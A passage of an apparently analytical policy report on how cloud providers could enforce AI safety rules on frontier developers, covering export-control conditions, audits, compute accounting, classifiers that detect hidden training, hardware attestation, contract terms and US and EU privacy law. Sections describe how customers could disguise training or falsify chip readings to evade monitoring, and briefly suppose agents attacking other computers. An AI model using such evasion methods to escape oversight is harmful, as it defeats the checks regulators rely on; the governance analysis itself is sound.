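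The rule on data leaving the system was unusually specific. If someone could extract the weights through a connection in six months or less, the operator had to restrict that connection to a narrow, well-defined interface. For a model whose weights fill two terabytes, the rule would cover any connection faster than about 127 kilobytes per second, a small fraction of the speed of an ordinary home internet connection. Some of RAND's experts had thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would do little except disrupt legitimate work.

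The operator would have had to monitor its own compliance, keep records for five years and tell BIS if it failed to meet any condition. Once a year, an assessor accredited under the FedRAMP programme would have had to attest that the data centres met the general security standard. The attestation didn't cover the special rules for weights or the rules on customers, so BIS would have relied on the operator's own reports for these unless it used its power to audit records and facilities.

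Officials from the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce would have made the final decision on which buyers to approve, according to *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, CustomsMobile's copy of the federal regulations. Their committee needed a unanimous vote to approve a buyer but only a majority to remove one. BIS could also deny chips to an operator that broke the conditions. The approved buyers were to appear on a government list, so a chip vendor would not have had to judge an operator's security.

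The programme has a large gap as a precedent for safety rules. It required no dangerous-capability tests or safety framework, and BIS stated that the conditions did not prevent a company from intentionally publishing a model's weights. A developer could therefore have released a dangerous model even if the operator had protected it perfectly.

The conditions were never tested. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until 15 January 2026 to meet its main security conditions. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS promised a formal notice and a replacement, but the conditions were still in the regulations on 26 August 2026, as CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* shows. A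 regulator could borrow much of the text, but there is no evidence from the programme about what compliance would have cost or whether it would have prevented theft.

### Which audits exist?

Security audits of data centres are well established. Accredited assessors examine cloud companies for FedRAMP, and BIS was able to rely on them because the standard and the profession both existed. A provider could already require a similar report from a developer, at least for the systems that will hold the model's weights.

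Audits of AI safety are at a much earlier stage. The signatories of the White House Accord plan to hire auditors before they agree on minimum standards for the controls those auditors will check. Crowell & Moring reports that California's process for validating AI auditors comes from laws signed only in October 2026. As of December 2026, there is no common safety certificate that a provider could demand from every frontier developer.

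An auditor also has to know what to measure. For security, the auditor can try to break in, inspect the locks and count the people who have access. For safety, the easiest thing to check is whether the developer followed its own framework. A clean report would show that the developer ran the tests it promised, but not that the tests were good. Heim and colleagues suggest that confidential computing might one day let a developer prove that it ran a particular evaluation without revealing its code.

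### Whose signature should the provider accept?

A developer's own signed statement, or self-attestation, is the easiest and quickest proof to get. Like a robocall filing, it gives the regulator a promise to enforce, but the provider can check only that the form is complete, which is almost no evidence of safety. If the law also required providers to satisfy themselves that the statement was reasonable, they would have to judge AI safety questions they aren't equipped to answer.

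An outside audit moves most of that judgement to someone with more expertise. Unless the law specifies otherwise, the provider must still decide which auditors are acceptable, how old a report can be, and what to do if the auditor finds a mix of minor and serious faults. The developer usually pays the auditor, and may look for a lenient one. Official accreditation and a clear pass or fail would remove most of the provider's discretion, but the auditor would still have an interest in keeping the client.

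Requiring a government certificate leaves the provider the least discretion. The provider looks up the developer on an official list and supplies compute only if the certificate is valid. It can't quietly relax the standard for a favoured customer or invent a stricter one for a rival. The government would need staff who can judge the evidence quickly enough that clusters don't sit idle. Under a procedure like the Diffusion Rule's, one reluctant department could block an application indefinitely.

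Regulators could combine the last two. Accredited auditors would examine the developer, the regulator would issue a certificate based on their report, and the provider would check the certificate at each of the four stages. The certificate should name the developer, the data centre, the maximum amount of compute and an expiry date. Otherwise, a developer could use a certificate for a modest run to start a much larger one. If the certificate allowed 5 × 10^26 operations, the provider could stop the run when its own estimate of the compute used reached that figure, without having to decide whether the model was dangerous.

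## What can a provider see of a customer's work?

To stop a training run at the limit on the developer's certificate, a cloud company must know how much compute the run has used. It can estimate this from records it already keeps for billing. With a little more data, it can usually tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. It can't see what the model is able to do or how the developer has tested it.

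### What providers already record

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers in late 2023 and early 2024 and read the privacy policies of a sample of large and small ones. They found that providers already collect most of the useful data in order to bill customers, catch fraud and keep the machines working.

| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
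|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment card, IP addresses | Yes | Often |
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster readings | Power draw, network traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Chip readings | How busy the processor and its memory are | Sometimes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
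| Content | Code, training data, training settings | No | The provider can't normally look |

Billing records are the hardest to fake. A customer can give a false name or connect through another country, but it can't use 50,000 of a provider's chips while renting only 5,000.

How much a provider sees inside each machine depends on the type of rental. Often the provider's software runs underneath the customer's and can take readings from the chips. In a *bare-metal* rental, the customer is responsible for all the software on the machine, so the provider may have to rely on power draw, network traffic and billing records. Contracts and privacy law also limit what data the provider may collect and how it may use them.

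Each provider also sees only its own machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates billing records as ready for regulators to use now, but notes that they don't cover chips on a developer's own premises or add up a customer's use across several providers.

### Counting the operations

*Compute accounting* means estimating how many operations a customer has run. The simplest method multiplies the number of chips by the time they were in use, the peak speed of each chip, and its *utilisation*, the share of that peak speed it reaches.

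Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilisation, the sum for a run of 10^26 operations works out as follows:

1. One chip performs 989 trillion × 0.4, or about 396 trillion, operations per second.
2. To reach 10^26 operations, the customer needs about 253 billion chip-seconds, or 70 million chip-hours.
3. A cluster of 100,000 chips takes about 702 hours, or 29 days.

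In this example, the provider would send Egan and Heim's 50% warning at 35 million chip-hours, on about day 15, and their 80% warning at 56 million, on about day 23. The customer would have two weeks to complete its checks after the first warning and about six days after the second.

Utilisation is the least certain part of the estimate, because the provider may have to guess it. If the chips actually ran at 50%, the customer would reach 10^26 operations after 56 million chip-hours, just as the provider sent its 80% warning. If they ran at 30%, the provider would cut the customer off after only three-quarters of the permitted compute. The estimate also depends on the type of arithmetic, because the figure of 989 trillion is for 16-bit numbers and an H100 can process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast.

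Providers can reduce the error by taking measurements. Counters on the chips record how many instructions the chips execute, and the flow of data to and from memory gives another estimate. Power draw helps less, since it doesn't rise in exact proportion to the work.

Even a perfect count of a customer's operations would include experiments and unrelated jobs as well as any final training run. Egan and Heim say developers may use two to four times as much compute in total as they use for the final training run, so a customer whose total reached 10^26 operations might have trained a model with only 2.5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25.

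The law would have to define which compute counts. Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that ambiguities in the accounting method create loopholes, and they propose seven principles for a standard. A standard might have to settle questions such as whether to include abandoned runs, or the compute another company used to train a model that the developer then trained further.

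Heim and colleagues propose that providers estimate how fast a customer is computing as well as the total computing it has used, because a developer could do part of a run with one provider and finish it with another. In the example above, ten days on 100,000 chips would reach only about a third of the threshold. But few customers need a cluster that large for a small model, so its size alone would give the provider a reason to ask questions.

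Despite these problems, the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the facts about AI development that outsiders can verify now or could soon.

### Telling training from inference

To find out how many of a customer's chip-hours went into training, the provider needs *workload classification*, which means inferring the type of job from technical signals without reading the customer's code or data.

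Training repeats a cycle of three steps. In the forward pass, the model processes data and makes predictions. In the backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations, the software calculates how each of the model's weights should change. The optimiser update then changes them. Inference needs only the forward pass, so a chip's power draw follows different patterns during training and inference.

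Training also makes many chips work in step, which produces large peaks in power use. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier study of cloud data centres in which training left only about 3% of the rated power unused, compared with about 21% for inference. A provider can also look for other signs of frontier training, such as tens of thousands of chips joined by fast connections, steady use, and little traffic to the internet.

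*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested how well software can recognise training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already supply, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Over 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, the classifier told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It missed about 1% of the training and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work.

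Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and measured the current about 10 million times a second for five seconds at a time. Their classifier sorted the work into training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it had not been trained on.

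*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) replicated this classifier and got almost as good a result, scoring 0.933 against the 0.955 that Gargiulo and Kulp had reported, where 1 is a perfect score. The paper is about a slightly different task, checking whether a chip's current fits the work that the customer has declared. This check would suit a cloud company, which could ask for the declaration in the rental contract and investigate only when the readings didn't match.

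A 3% false-alarm rate could still mean that most flagged jobs are not training runs. If a provider tested 1,000 jobs, ten of which were training runs, it would correctly flag about ten and wrongly flag about 30 at Rahman and Tajdari's error rates. It could avoid most of these false alarms by testing only customers with enough chip-hours for a frontier run. It could also demand stronger evidence before flagging a job, though it would then miss more training runs.

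The experiments were also tiny by frontier standards. Rahman and Tajdari used machines with at most eight chips, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip and models of 4 billion to 21 billion parameters. Accuracy may also drop on new hardware. Rahman and Tajdari's classifiers usually stayed above 90% accuracy when trained on one data-centre chip and tested on another, but those trained on consumer chips often fell below 50% on data-centre chips.

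Training is harder to recognise from the electricity use of a whole site than from that of individual machines. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) treats a site's meter reading as the sum of one large training run and many smaller training and fine-tuning jobs. The smaller jobs have their own regular patterns of power use, which can resemble that of the large run. A cloud company can avoid much of this confusion by measuring each machine separately, but an inspector with access only to the site's meter can't. In April 2026, Ansari knew of no published study that measured how often power-based detection of training raised false alarms.

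Some customers would try to disguise their training. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four ways of doing this, which slowed training by between 28% and 69%. When trained without examples of the hardest disguise, the classifier caught 48% to 88% of cases, and an extra rule raised that to at least 98%. Rahman and Tajdari, who tested a wider range of disguises, reported only 43% accuracy in their worst case. A slowdown of a third or more would be expensive for a frontier developer, but it might be worth the cost if the alternative was losing all access to compute.

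A developer that owns its machines could also falsify the readings, because it controls the software that reports them. The regulator would then need its own probe or a protected channel from the chip. A customer who rents machines has less opportunity to falsify readings if the provider's software takes them.

### What the readings leave out

Compute records may help enforce an export rule, but they are almost useless for finding out whether a developer ran a particular safety test.

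A rough calculation shows why. A model uses about two operations per parameter for each *token*, or fragment of a word, that it produces. Suppose a developer tests a model with 200 billion parameters by asking for 10,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each. The test takes about 2 × 10^19 operations, or 56 chip-hours on H100s at 10% utilisation. That is less than a millionth of the 70 million chip-hours in the earlier example. Skipping even a testing programme a thousand times larger would reduce the developer's bill by less than 0.1%.

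Even if the provider noticed a short inference job after training, it couldn't tell whether the job was a test for biological-weapons knowledge or a demonstration for investors, and it couldn't see the test's score. It couldn't check safeguards either. If a developer used a second model to block dangerous requests, the provider could see that some chips were running that model, but not whether it blocked anything.

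Total training compute is also an imperfect guide to a model's abilities. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe ways developers and users can improve a model without training a larger one, such as giving it more time to reason, connecting it to software tools, or supplying specialised data. In one of their examples, extra computation during use allowed a model with 4 billion parameters to match larger reasoning models, including a version of OpenAI's o3-mini. A provider that measured only training compute would miss these gains.

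### Can a chip prove what it has run?

Cloud customers can already hide more of their work from the provider by using *confidential computing*, in which the processor keeps code and data in a protected area that the provider's staff and software can't read. Nvidia's H100 and some data-centre processors from AMD and Intel support it. The provider can still count the chips and hours and measure the power draw from outside, so it can still account for the customer's compute use.

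The same hardware might let a customer prove selected facts while keeping everything else secret. This is *hardware attestation*, and for a safety test it might work in four steps:

1. The auditor and the developer agree on a test program, and each calculates its *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The developer loads the program and the model into the protected area.
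3. The program runs the test and reports the score, along with a hash of the model's weights.
4. The chip signs the report with a secret key that its manufacturer installed. The provider checks the signature and both hashes.

The provider would learn that a genuine chip had run the agreed test on a particular set of weights, without seeing the questions, the answers or the weights. It would also have to require the same hash of the weights when the developer deployed the model. Otherwise, the developer could test a harmless model and deploy a different one.

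Only part of this is ready:

| What the customer wants to prove | State of the technology |
|---|---|
| A genuine chip loaded a stated program in its protected mode | In commercial use |
| A particular model took a particular test and got a stated score | The components exist, but in 2024 Heim and colleagues said nobody had fully validated the method in production |
| A training run used only certain data, or a certain amount of compute | Research |
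| The test was a good one, or a safeguard works against new attacks | Hardware can't prove this |

Proofs about training are particularly difficult because a run uses thousands of chips over several weeks, and someone has to connect all their records. Heim and colleagues describe one method for verifying training data that would require the developer to share sensitive data with the verifier, which defeats much of the purpose. Ansari counts cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms.

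A tamper-resistant meter inside the chip would help, but Ansari also rates this as needing more research. He cites an estimate that the meter would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would then take four more years before enough chips had one.

For the next few years, a provider will probably have to rely on an auditor for most facts about a model. Attestation could make the auditor's certificate more useful by tying it to one exact set of weights.

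### An audit of how developers use their compute

An auditor can see much more than a cloud company can if the developer opens its own records. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) proposes such an audit. It calls for AI companies to slow down by moving compute away from research that makes models more capable, and the audit would check that they had done so. In a hypothetical example, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers.

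The audit has four steps:

1. *Log.* The company records the chip-hours for every job, with details such as the type of chip, the time and the person responsible. Research jobs also need their code and datasets, and inference jobs need the name of the model and the number of tokens.
2. *Classify.* AI software and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Work that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work. The company also estimates how much compute sat idle.
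3. *Disclose.* The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It describes about 30 projects that it classified as non-capabilities work, which it picks at random in proportion to their compute.
4. *Verify.* An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

The random sample would be good at exposing large-scale mislabelling. If 10% of the supposedly harmless compute went to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. If only 2% did, the chance would be about 45%. These figures assume that reviewers would recognise a mislabelled project from its description, which may be optimistic. Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities research is hard to define precisely and that many cases are borderline.

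They also say the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even against companies that tried hard to deceive them. This is the designers' own estimate, so regulators should treat it cautiously until someone has tried to cheat a working version.

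An error of 6% could also hide a lot of work. If it means 6% of all the company's compute, a company with the equivalent of one million H100s could hide the use of 60,000 chips, which at 40% utilisation would reach 10^26 operations in about 49 days. The audit might therefore show that a company had cut its capabilities research by two-thirds, but not rule out a single forbidden training run.

A cloud company couldn't carry out this audit from its own records, because it doesn't hold the code, datasets and conversations that reviewers would need. But it could check the developer's total compute. One of the main loopholes that Dean and Larsen worry about is compute missing from the developer's own log. If the developer logged 50 million chip-hours and its providers had billed it for 60 million, the auditor would know that the log was incomplete. The providers would need to reveal only the type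 of chip and the hours.

### Why inference and agents are harder to judge

A frontier training run is one large job that lasts for weeks, while inference usually consists of many small requests, often sent by other software. *Beyond Training* points out that the compute thresholds in existing laws don't cover inference, and that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy much more than monitoring a training run does.

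The provider may not see the requests that users send to a model. If a developer rents raw computing power and serves its model from there, the requests go to the developer's software, and the provider sees encrypted traffic and how busy its chips are. It might notice that use had doubled, but it couldn't tell whether the developer had gained customers or had started running the model for longer on each question.

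*Agents*, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, make this worse. Two developers might each use 10,000 chips for inference, one to answer the public's questions and the other to run agents that design its next model. The second might exchange less data with the internet, which would give the provider a clue. But agents that search the web or test software on outside machines also produce traffic, and the provider couldn't tell from its volume whether the agents had permission to use those machines.

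Some inference is also part of training. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces many attempts at a task and then learns from the ones that succeed. Producing the attempts is inference, and Dean and Larsen count it as internal inference in their audit. A classifier that judged one chip at a time might therefore label most of a cluster as inference while the developer was using it to train a model. The provider would have to notice that the chips producing attempts kept receiving new weights from the chips doing the learning to recognise this as training.

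The technology for monitoring and controlling inference is more advanced than these difficulties suggest, but it depends on the developer's cooperation. *Beyond Training* rates 20 mechanisms and finds that 15 rest on technology already in commercial use. None is adequate against a highly capable, state-level operator that itself serves the model and wants to deceive the regulator.

A cloud company could more easily enforce a limit on how many chips a developer may use for inference before filing a final evaluation report. The provider would only have to count chips, although it would need the developer's word or a good classifier to know which ones were running the new model.

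## What do law and contract let a provider inspect?

A cloud company's own contracts, as well as the law, limit when it can read a customer's code. The largest providers promise not to access customers' files, but they promise much less about billing records and keep broad rights to cut customers off.

### What the contracts promise

Amazon rents out computing power through Amazon Web Services (AWS). In its customer agreement, AWS (2026) promises not to access or use a customer's content except to provide the service, comply with the law or obey a binding government order. It must tell the customer about any such legal demand unless the law forbids it. A developer's code, training data and model weights would count as content. Account information falls under AWS's *Privacy Notice* (2026), which does not cover content.

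Microsoft denies its staff access to customer data by default, according to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a legal analysis of government-ordered monitoring of AI training. Google Cloud has more freedom, because a 2025 version of its standard terms lets it review a customer's applications and data when it investigates a possible breach of its acceptable-use policy. It could therefore open a developer's unencrypted files without a court order, but only to look for something the policy forbids.

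| Company | Access to customers' content | Relevant bans | When it may suspend service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Only to provide the service or comply with the law | Illegal activity, encouraging serious harm, attacks on networks | Immediately on notice, if the use threatens anyone's security, could create liability or materially breaches the agreement |
| Microsoft | None by default | Uses that break a law or government order, malware, attacks on networks | During a breach, with notice when reasonable |
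| Google | May review it when investigating a breach | Illegal activity, violence that can cause death, destructive software | If the customer doesn't fix a breach within 24 hours, or immediately to protect the service or comply with the law |

Microsoft's suspension terms come from an undated copy on a reseller's website, and Google's come from the 2025 version, so the current wording may differ. All of these terms are standard, but frontier developers usually negotiate their own. Google says its online terms don't apply to customers who signed an offline version. A developer with a contract worth billions of dollars may have negotiated stronger privacy protections or fewer grounds for suspension, but outsiders usually can't check.

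### Does any clause cover unsafe AI development?

Amazon's and Google's lists of forbidden uses don't mention training a dangerous model or skipping a safety test, and neither do the main prohibitions in Microsoft's. Amazon's list (AWS, 2021) has only six items. Google Cloud's mentions AI only to say that the policy also applies to customers' use of agents.

Amazon's separate policy on responsible AI (AWS, 2025) requires customers who use its AI services for decisions such as medical diagnosis to assess the risks and add suitable testing and human oversight. They must also describe their intended uses if Amazon asks. A provider could put similar questions to a frontier developer, but this policy covers AI services that Amazon supplies, so it probably doesn't apply to a developer that rents bare machines and installs its own software.

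The bans on illegal use are broader. If a law prohibited a training run until the developer had a valid certificate, starting without one would breach all three companies' terms. It's less clear that breaking existing safety laws would. A developer that failed to publish its safety framework would break California's SB 53, but that wouldn't obviously make its use of the rented machines illegal. Microsoft also forbids uses that a government order prohibits, so continuing a run after an order to stop it would breach Microsoft's terms.

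Google also bans "High Risk Activities", which its terms have defined as activities where the use or failure of the service could be expected to cause death, injury or damage. Amazon may suspend a customer whose use poses a security risk to any third party. Either clause might cover a developer whose agents were attacking other companies' computers. Both would be harder to apply to a training run that had not yet hurt anyone, because the provider would have to show that its fears were reasonable.

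Amazon can avoid that argument because its standard agreement lets it drop a customer for any reason with 30 days' notice, or immediately to comply with a government request, even a non-binding one. The agreement also excludes liability for lost profits and caps most other damages at what the customer paid for the service over the previous 12 months. An ordinary customer would therefore struggle to recover the cost of a ruined project.

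Providers could also add a safety clause quickly. Amazon's changes to its agreement take effect when it posts them, and Google's material changes usually do so after 30 days. Google may already have widened its suspension terms. *Change record* (2026), from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, describes a September 2026 update about customers who pose financial or behavioural risks. The update appears to deal mainly with unpaid bills and dishonest dealing, not AI safety.

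Cloud providers monitor what customers ask of the AI models they host. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon may run automated checks on its model-hosting service and, in limited cases, store or review inputs and outputs. In October 2024, Google Cloud added a clause on abuse of its generative AI services. Neither company claims a similar routine right to examine models that customers train on rented chips.

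### What may a provider tell the US government?

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what cloud companies can disclose. It covers companies that offer storage or processing to the public, as most firms that rent out AI chips do. A company that builds a data centre for a single developer might not count as serving the public.

The Act largely leaves a provider free to look at data on its own systems. But it bars the provider from knowingly giving a government agency a customer's content or records unless an exception applies. An agency can get basic details, such as names, connection times and means of payment, with a subpoena. It generally needs a court order for other records and a warrant for content. It is unclear whether a subpoena would cover a detailed history of chip use.

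These limits complicated the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal to make cloud companies report foreign customers' large training runs. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, supported the aim of preventing malicious use, but its *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* argued that the rule would require companies to disclose email addresses, telephone numbers and payment details that the Act protects. CDT urged Commerce to drop the compelled disclosures, limit them to companies the Act doesn't cover, or explain how the disclosures complied with the Act.

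CDT's objection is strong against a regulation, because an agency can't override an act of Congress, and neither can a state. California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to give customer records to the attorney general on request, which might have conflicted with the Act. Congress could remove the problem by creating an exception, as it has for reports of child sexual abuse material.

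The Act's existing exceptions could also help. A provider may disclose records if the customer consents, so a developer could agree in its contract to regular reports on its chip-hours. If the provider believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, it may warn the government without waiting for a subpoena. The Act also lets a provider give customer records, though not content, to private parties, so a cloud company could send billing totals to an independent auditor unless its contract or a privacy law forbids it.

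### When does a company's search become the government's?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't stop a cloud company from searching customers' files for its own reasons, but it can apply if the company is acting for the government.

In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that required some drug and alcohol tests for railway workers and permitted others. The Court applied the Fourth Amendment even to the permitted tests, because the government had removed legal obstacles to them, made clear that it wanted them and planned to share the results. The Fourth Amendment could likewise apply to a supposedly voluntary programme in which cloud companies read developers' code for a regulator.

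But the Court also upheld the railway tests, ruling that the need for safe trains justified testing workers without a warrant or suspicion of a particular worker. Even if a compute provider became an agent of the government, its searches would be lawful if they were reasonable.

Lower courts use several tests to decide whether a company is a government agent. Some courts ask whether the government knew about and accepted the search, and whether the company meant to help the government or pursue its own ends. Other courts ask whether the government compelled the search. Lu describes a case in which a court accepted Facebook's brief statement that it had an independent business reason to look for child abuse images. A cloud company that began examining customers' training data only after a law required it would find it harder to claim an independent business reason.

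Courts have also considered how much further the government may look after receiving a company's report. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software flagged one image attached to an email. An analyst at the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives such reports, then opened the email and all its attachments. A federal appeals court treated NCMEC as part of the government and held that it had gone further than AOL's own search.

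Courts disagree about whether the government needs a warrant to look at files that software has flagged but no employee has opened. The Ninth Circuit has required one. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits have allowed the government to look without one, and the Sixth did so partly because Google's matching software was reliable. A flag from software that recognises AI training would be weaker support for opening a customer's files, because even a correct flag would show only that the customer was training a model.

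### Why reporting child abuse images is a poor model

US law requires online providers, including cloud companies, to report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they know about it, but doesn't require them to search for it. Many companies search anyway, usually by calculating a short code from each file and comparing it with a list of codes for known images.

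The method works because the same images circulate repeatedly and are illegal no matter who has them. A new frontier model is not on any such list. An employee who opened its weights would see billions of numbers, which would not show whether the model could help make a weapon. To find out, the employee would have to run the model through many tests, and experts might still disagree about the results.

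A provider could use file matching for the narrower task of finding a stolen copy of a known model, but a thief could encrypt the weights or change one slightly so that an ordinary file hash no longer matched.

The rule that companies must report what they know, but need not search for it, is also harder to apply to AI. Companies have a reason to search for child abuse images because hosting them could damage their reputations. A cloud provider has less reason to examine a profitable developer's models, but if the law required it to search customers' content, courts would be more likely to treat it as the government's agent.

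### What *Carpenter* changed

Americans have traditionally had little Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a company. In 1976 the Supreme Court applied this rule to a bank's records of a customer's account, and in 1979 it applied the rule to the telephone numbers a person dialled.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception. Police had obtained 127 days of a suspect's location records from his phone companies without a warrant. The Court held that this was a search, even though the companies owned the records. It reasoned that such records reveal a person's movements in great detail, that the phone creates them automatically, and that people can hardly live without a phone. The Court called its decision narrow and kept the older rule for ordinary business records.

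A developer's monthly total of chip-hours is much more like a bank record than a detailed record of someone's life. The developer chose to rent the chips, negotiated the price and knows the provider counts the hours. Lu also concludes that the Fourth Amendment probably doesn't protect records of how much compute a customer bought or used.

More detailed readings are harder to classify. In 2018, the Seventh Circuit held that a city-owned electricity company searched people's homes when it recorded their power use every 15 minutes, because the pattern showed what they were doing inside. The court allowed the readings because they helped modernise the grid and the city wasn't using them to prosecute anyone. Power readings from a rented AI chip can also show what a customer is doing, though courts give homes more protection than businesses.

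### How far does Lu's argument reach?

Lu argues that a law forcing cloud companies to read encrypted customer data could violate the Fourth Amendment by making them carry out unreasonable searches. The law might also violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people say things, by forcing companies to write software that breaks their own privacy promises.

Little of this applies to billing records:

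| What the provider would supply | Fourth Amendment | First Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details and chip-hours | Probably no protection for the customer | Probably allowed, as plain facts the company already has |
| Detailed power and chip readings | Unsettled | Probably allowed if the company already collects them |
| An opinion on whether a model is dangerous | Depends on what the company had to examine | Open to challenge, because it requires a judgement |
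| Code, training data and weights | Likely protection, especially if the customer encrypted them | Open to challenge if the company must build a way to decrypt them |

Lu's case for protecting content is persuasive but not conclusive. As she notes, courts have not settled whether people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in cloud data, and the legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption alone doesn't create one. Many of the cases she relies on concern individuals facing criminal charges, whose phones and emails revealed their private lives. A frontier developer is a large company, and courts often let regulators inspect businesses more freely than individuals.

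The claim about compelled speech is less certain. A similar dispute arose in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to write software to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way before the courts settled the question. CALEA already requires telephone companies to build in wiretap access, but not to break their customers' own encryption. A narrow duty to build a tool for halting jobs would be easier to defend than a general duty to break encryption.

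Consent would avoid some of these problems, but courts disagree about whether people consent to searches by accepting standard terms. Lu thinks the big cloud companies' current terms may be too vague. A negotiated contract that named the records, the inspector and the purpose would be much better evidence of consent than a click to accept terms that few people read.

The provider also has Fourth Amendment rights. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because it gave hotels no chance to challenge a demand before complying. A compute law that let officials demand extra records on the spot would risk being struck down for the same reason. Routine reporting requirements are safer, since in 1974 the Court rejected banks' Fourth Amendment challenge to the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules.

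### What does EU law allow?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when a developer's files contain information about identifiable people, as most large training datasets do. The developer is usually the *controller*, which decides why and how to use the data. The cloud company is the *processor*, which must follow the developer's documented instructions.

A processor can't search the dataset for its own safety investigation unless EU or member-state law requires it to, and it must normally tell the controller about that requirement first. If it decides for itself to search, it is treated as a controller under the GDPR and needs its own legal basis. A US law requiring providers to read datasets wouldn't fall under the exception for EU and member-state law, so it could leave them with conflicting obligations in Europe.

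The GDPR is a smaller obstacle to counting chips. It doesn't protect a company's secrets as such, and a company's total chip-hours usually contain no personal data. The names and IP addresses of the developer's employees are personal data, so a reporting law should require no more of these than necessary.

The Digital Services Act adds a second limit by banning any general duty on *intermediary services* to monitor the information they transmit or store, or to look for signs of illegal activity. These services include cloud storage, though it is less clear how the ban applies to the rental of raw processing power. A duty to scan every customer's files for dangerous models would probably be unlawful unless the EU changed the Act. Authorities can still order a provider to act in a specific case, and a duty to report how many chips a customer rented wouldn't require the provider to examine stored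 information.

EU law also requires a hosting company to promptly tell the police when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. This duty could cover a customer who was using a model to plan an attack. It wouldn't cover most breaches of the AI Act, such as a missing evaluation, because these are not crimes of that kind.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

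In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals-intelligence unit, was storing recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's cloud. The reports described a huge archive, much of it in data centres in the Netherlands. Microsoft said its terms prohibited this use and hired a law firm to investigate.

On 25 September, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company's review had relied on its own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Microsoft had not read the ministry's content, he said, because of its privacy commitments to customers.

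The records supported parts of the reporting. They showed how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services, but they couldn't show what was on the recordings. Smith thanked The Guardian and said some of its sources had information Microsoft couldn't get without breaking its privacy commitments.

Microsoft had looked into the ministry's use of its technology before, and said in May 2025, after protests by employees, that it had found no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms. In the later review, Microsoft had specific allegations to compare with the records. An AI developer's employee or auditor could similarly tell a provider about a secret training run, and the provider could check its billing records for a cluster of the right size. Those records would be little help if the allegation was that the developer had faked a safety test.

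Seven weeks passed between the first reports and Microsoft's announcement, long enough for some very large training runs to finish. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud.

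## Would providers be strict with developers they own shares in and depend on?

Israel's defence ministry was only a customer of Microsoft, but Microsoft also owns about 24% of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and supplies about a ninth of Microsoft's revenue. If OpenAI missed a safety requirement and Microsoft stopped serving it, Microsoft could lose money on both the contract and its shares in OpenAI.

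### How much does Microsoft depend on OpenAI?

Microsoft received $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in the quarter to 30 September 2026, nearly 11% of its total revenue, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). In the fiscal year to June it received $24.1 billion, which The Next Web's *Microsoft's AI business is booming* describes as most of its AI business. Some of this money pays for cloud services and some is a share of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly 20%, but Microsoft does not publish the split. The revenue share is capped and runs until 2030. At the end of September, OpenAI also owed Microsoft $7.2 billion for past transactions, which it would find harder to pay without compute.

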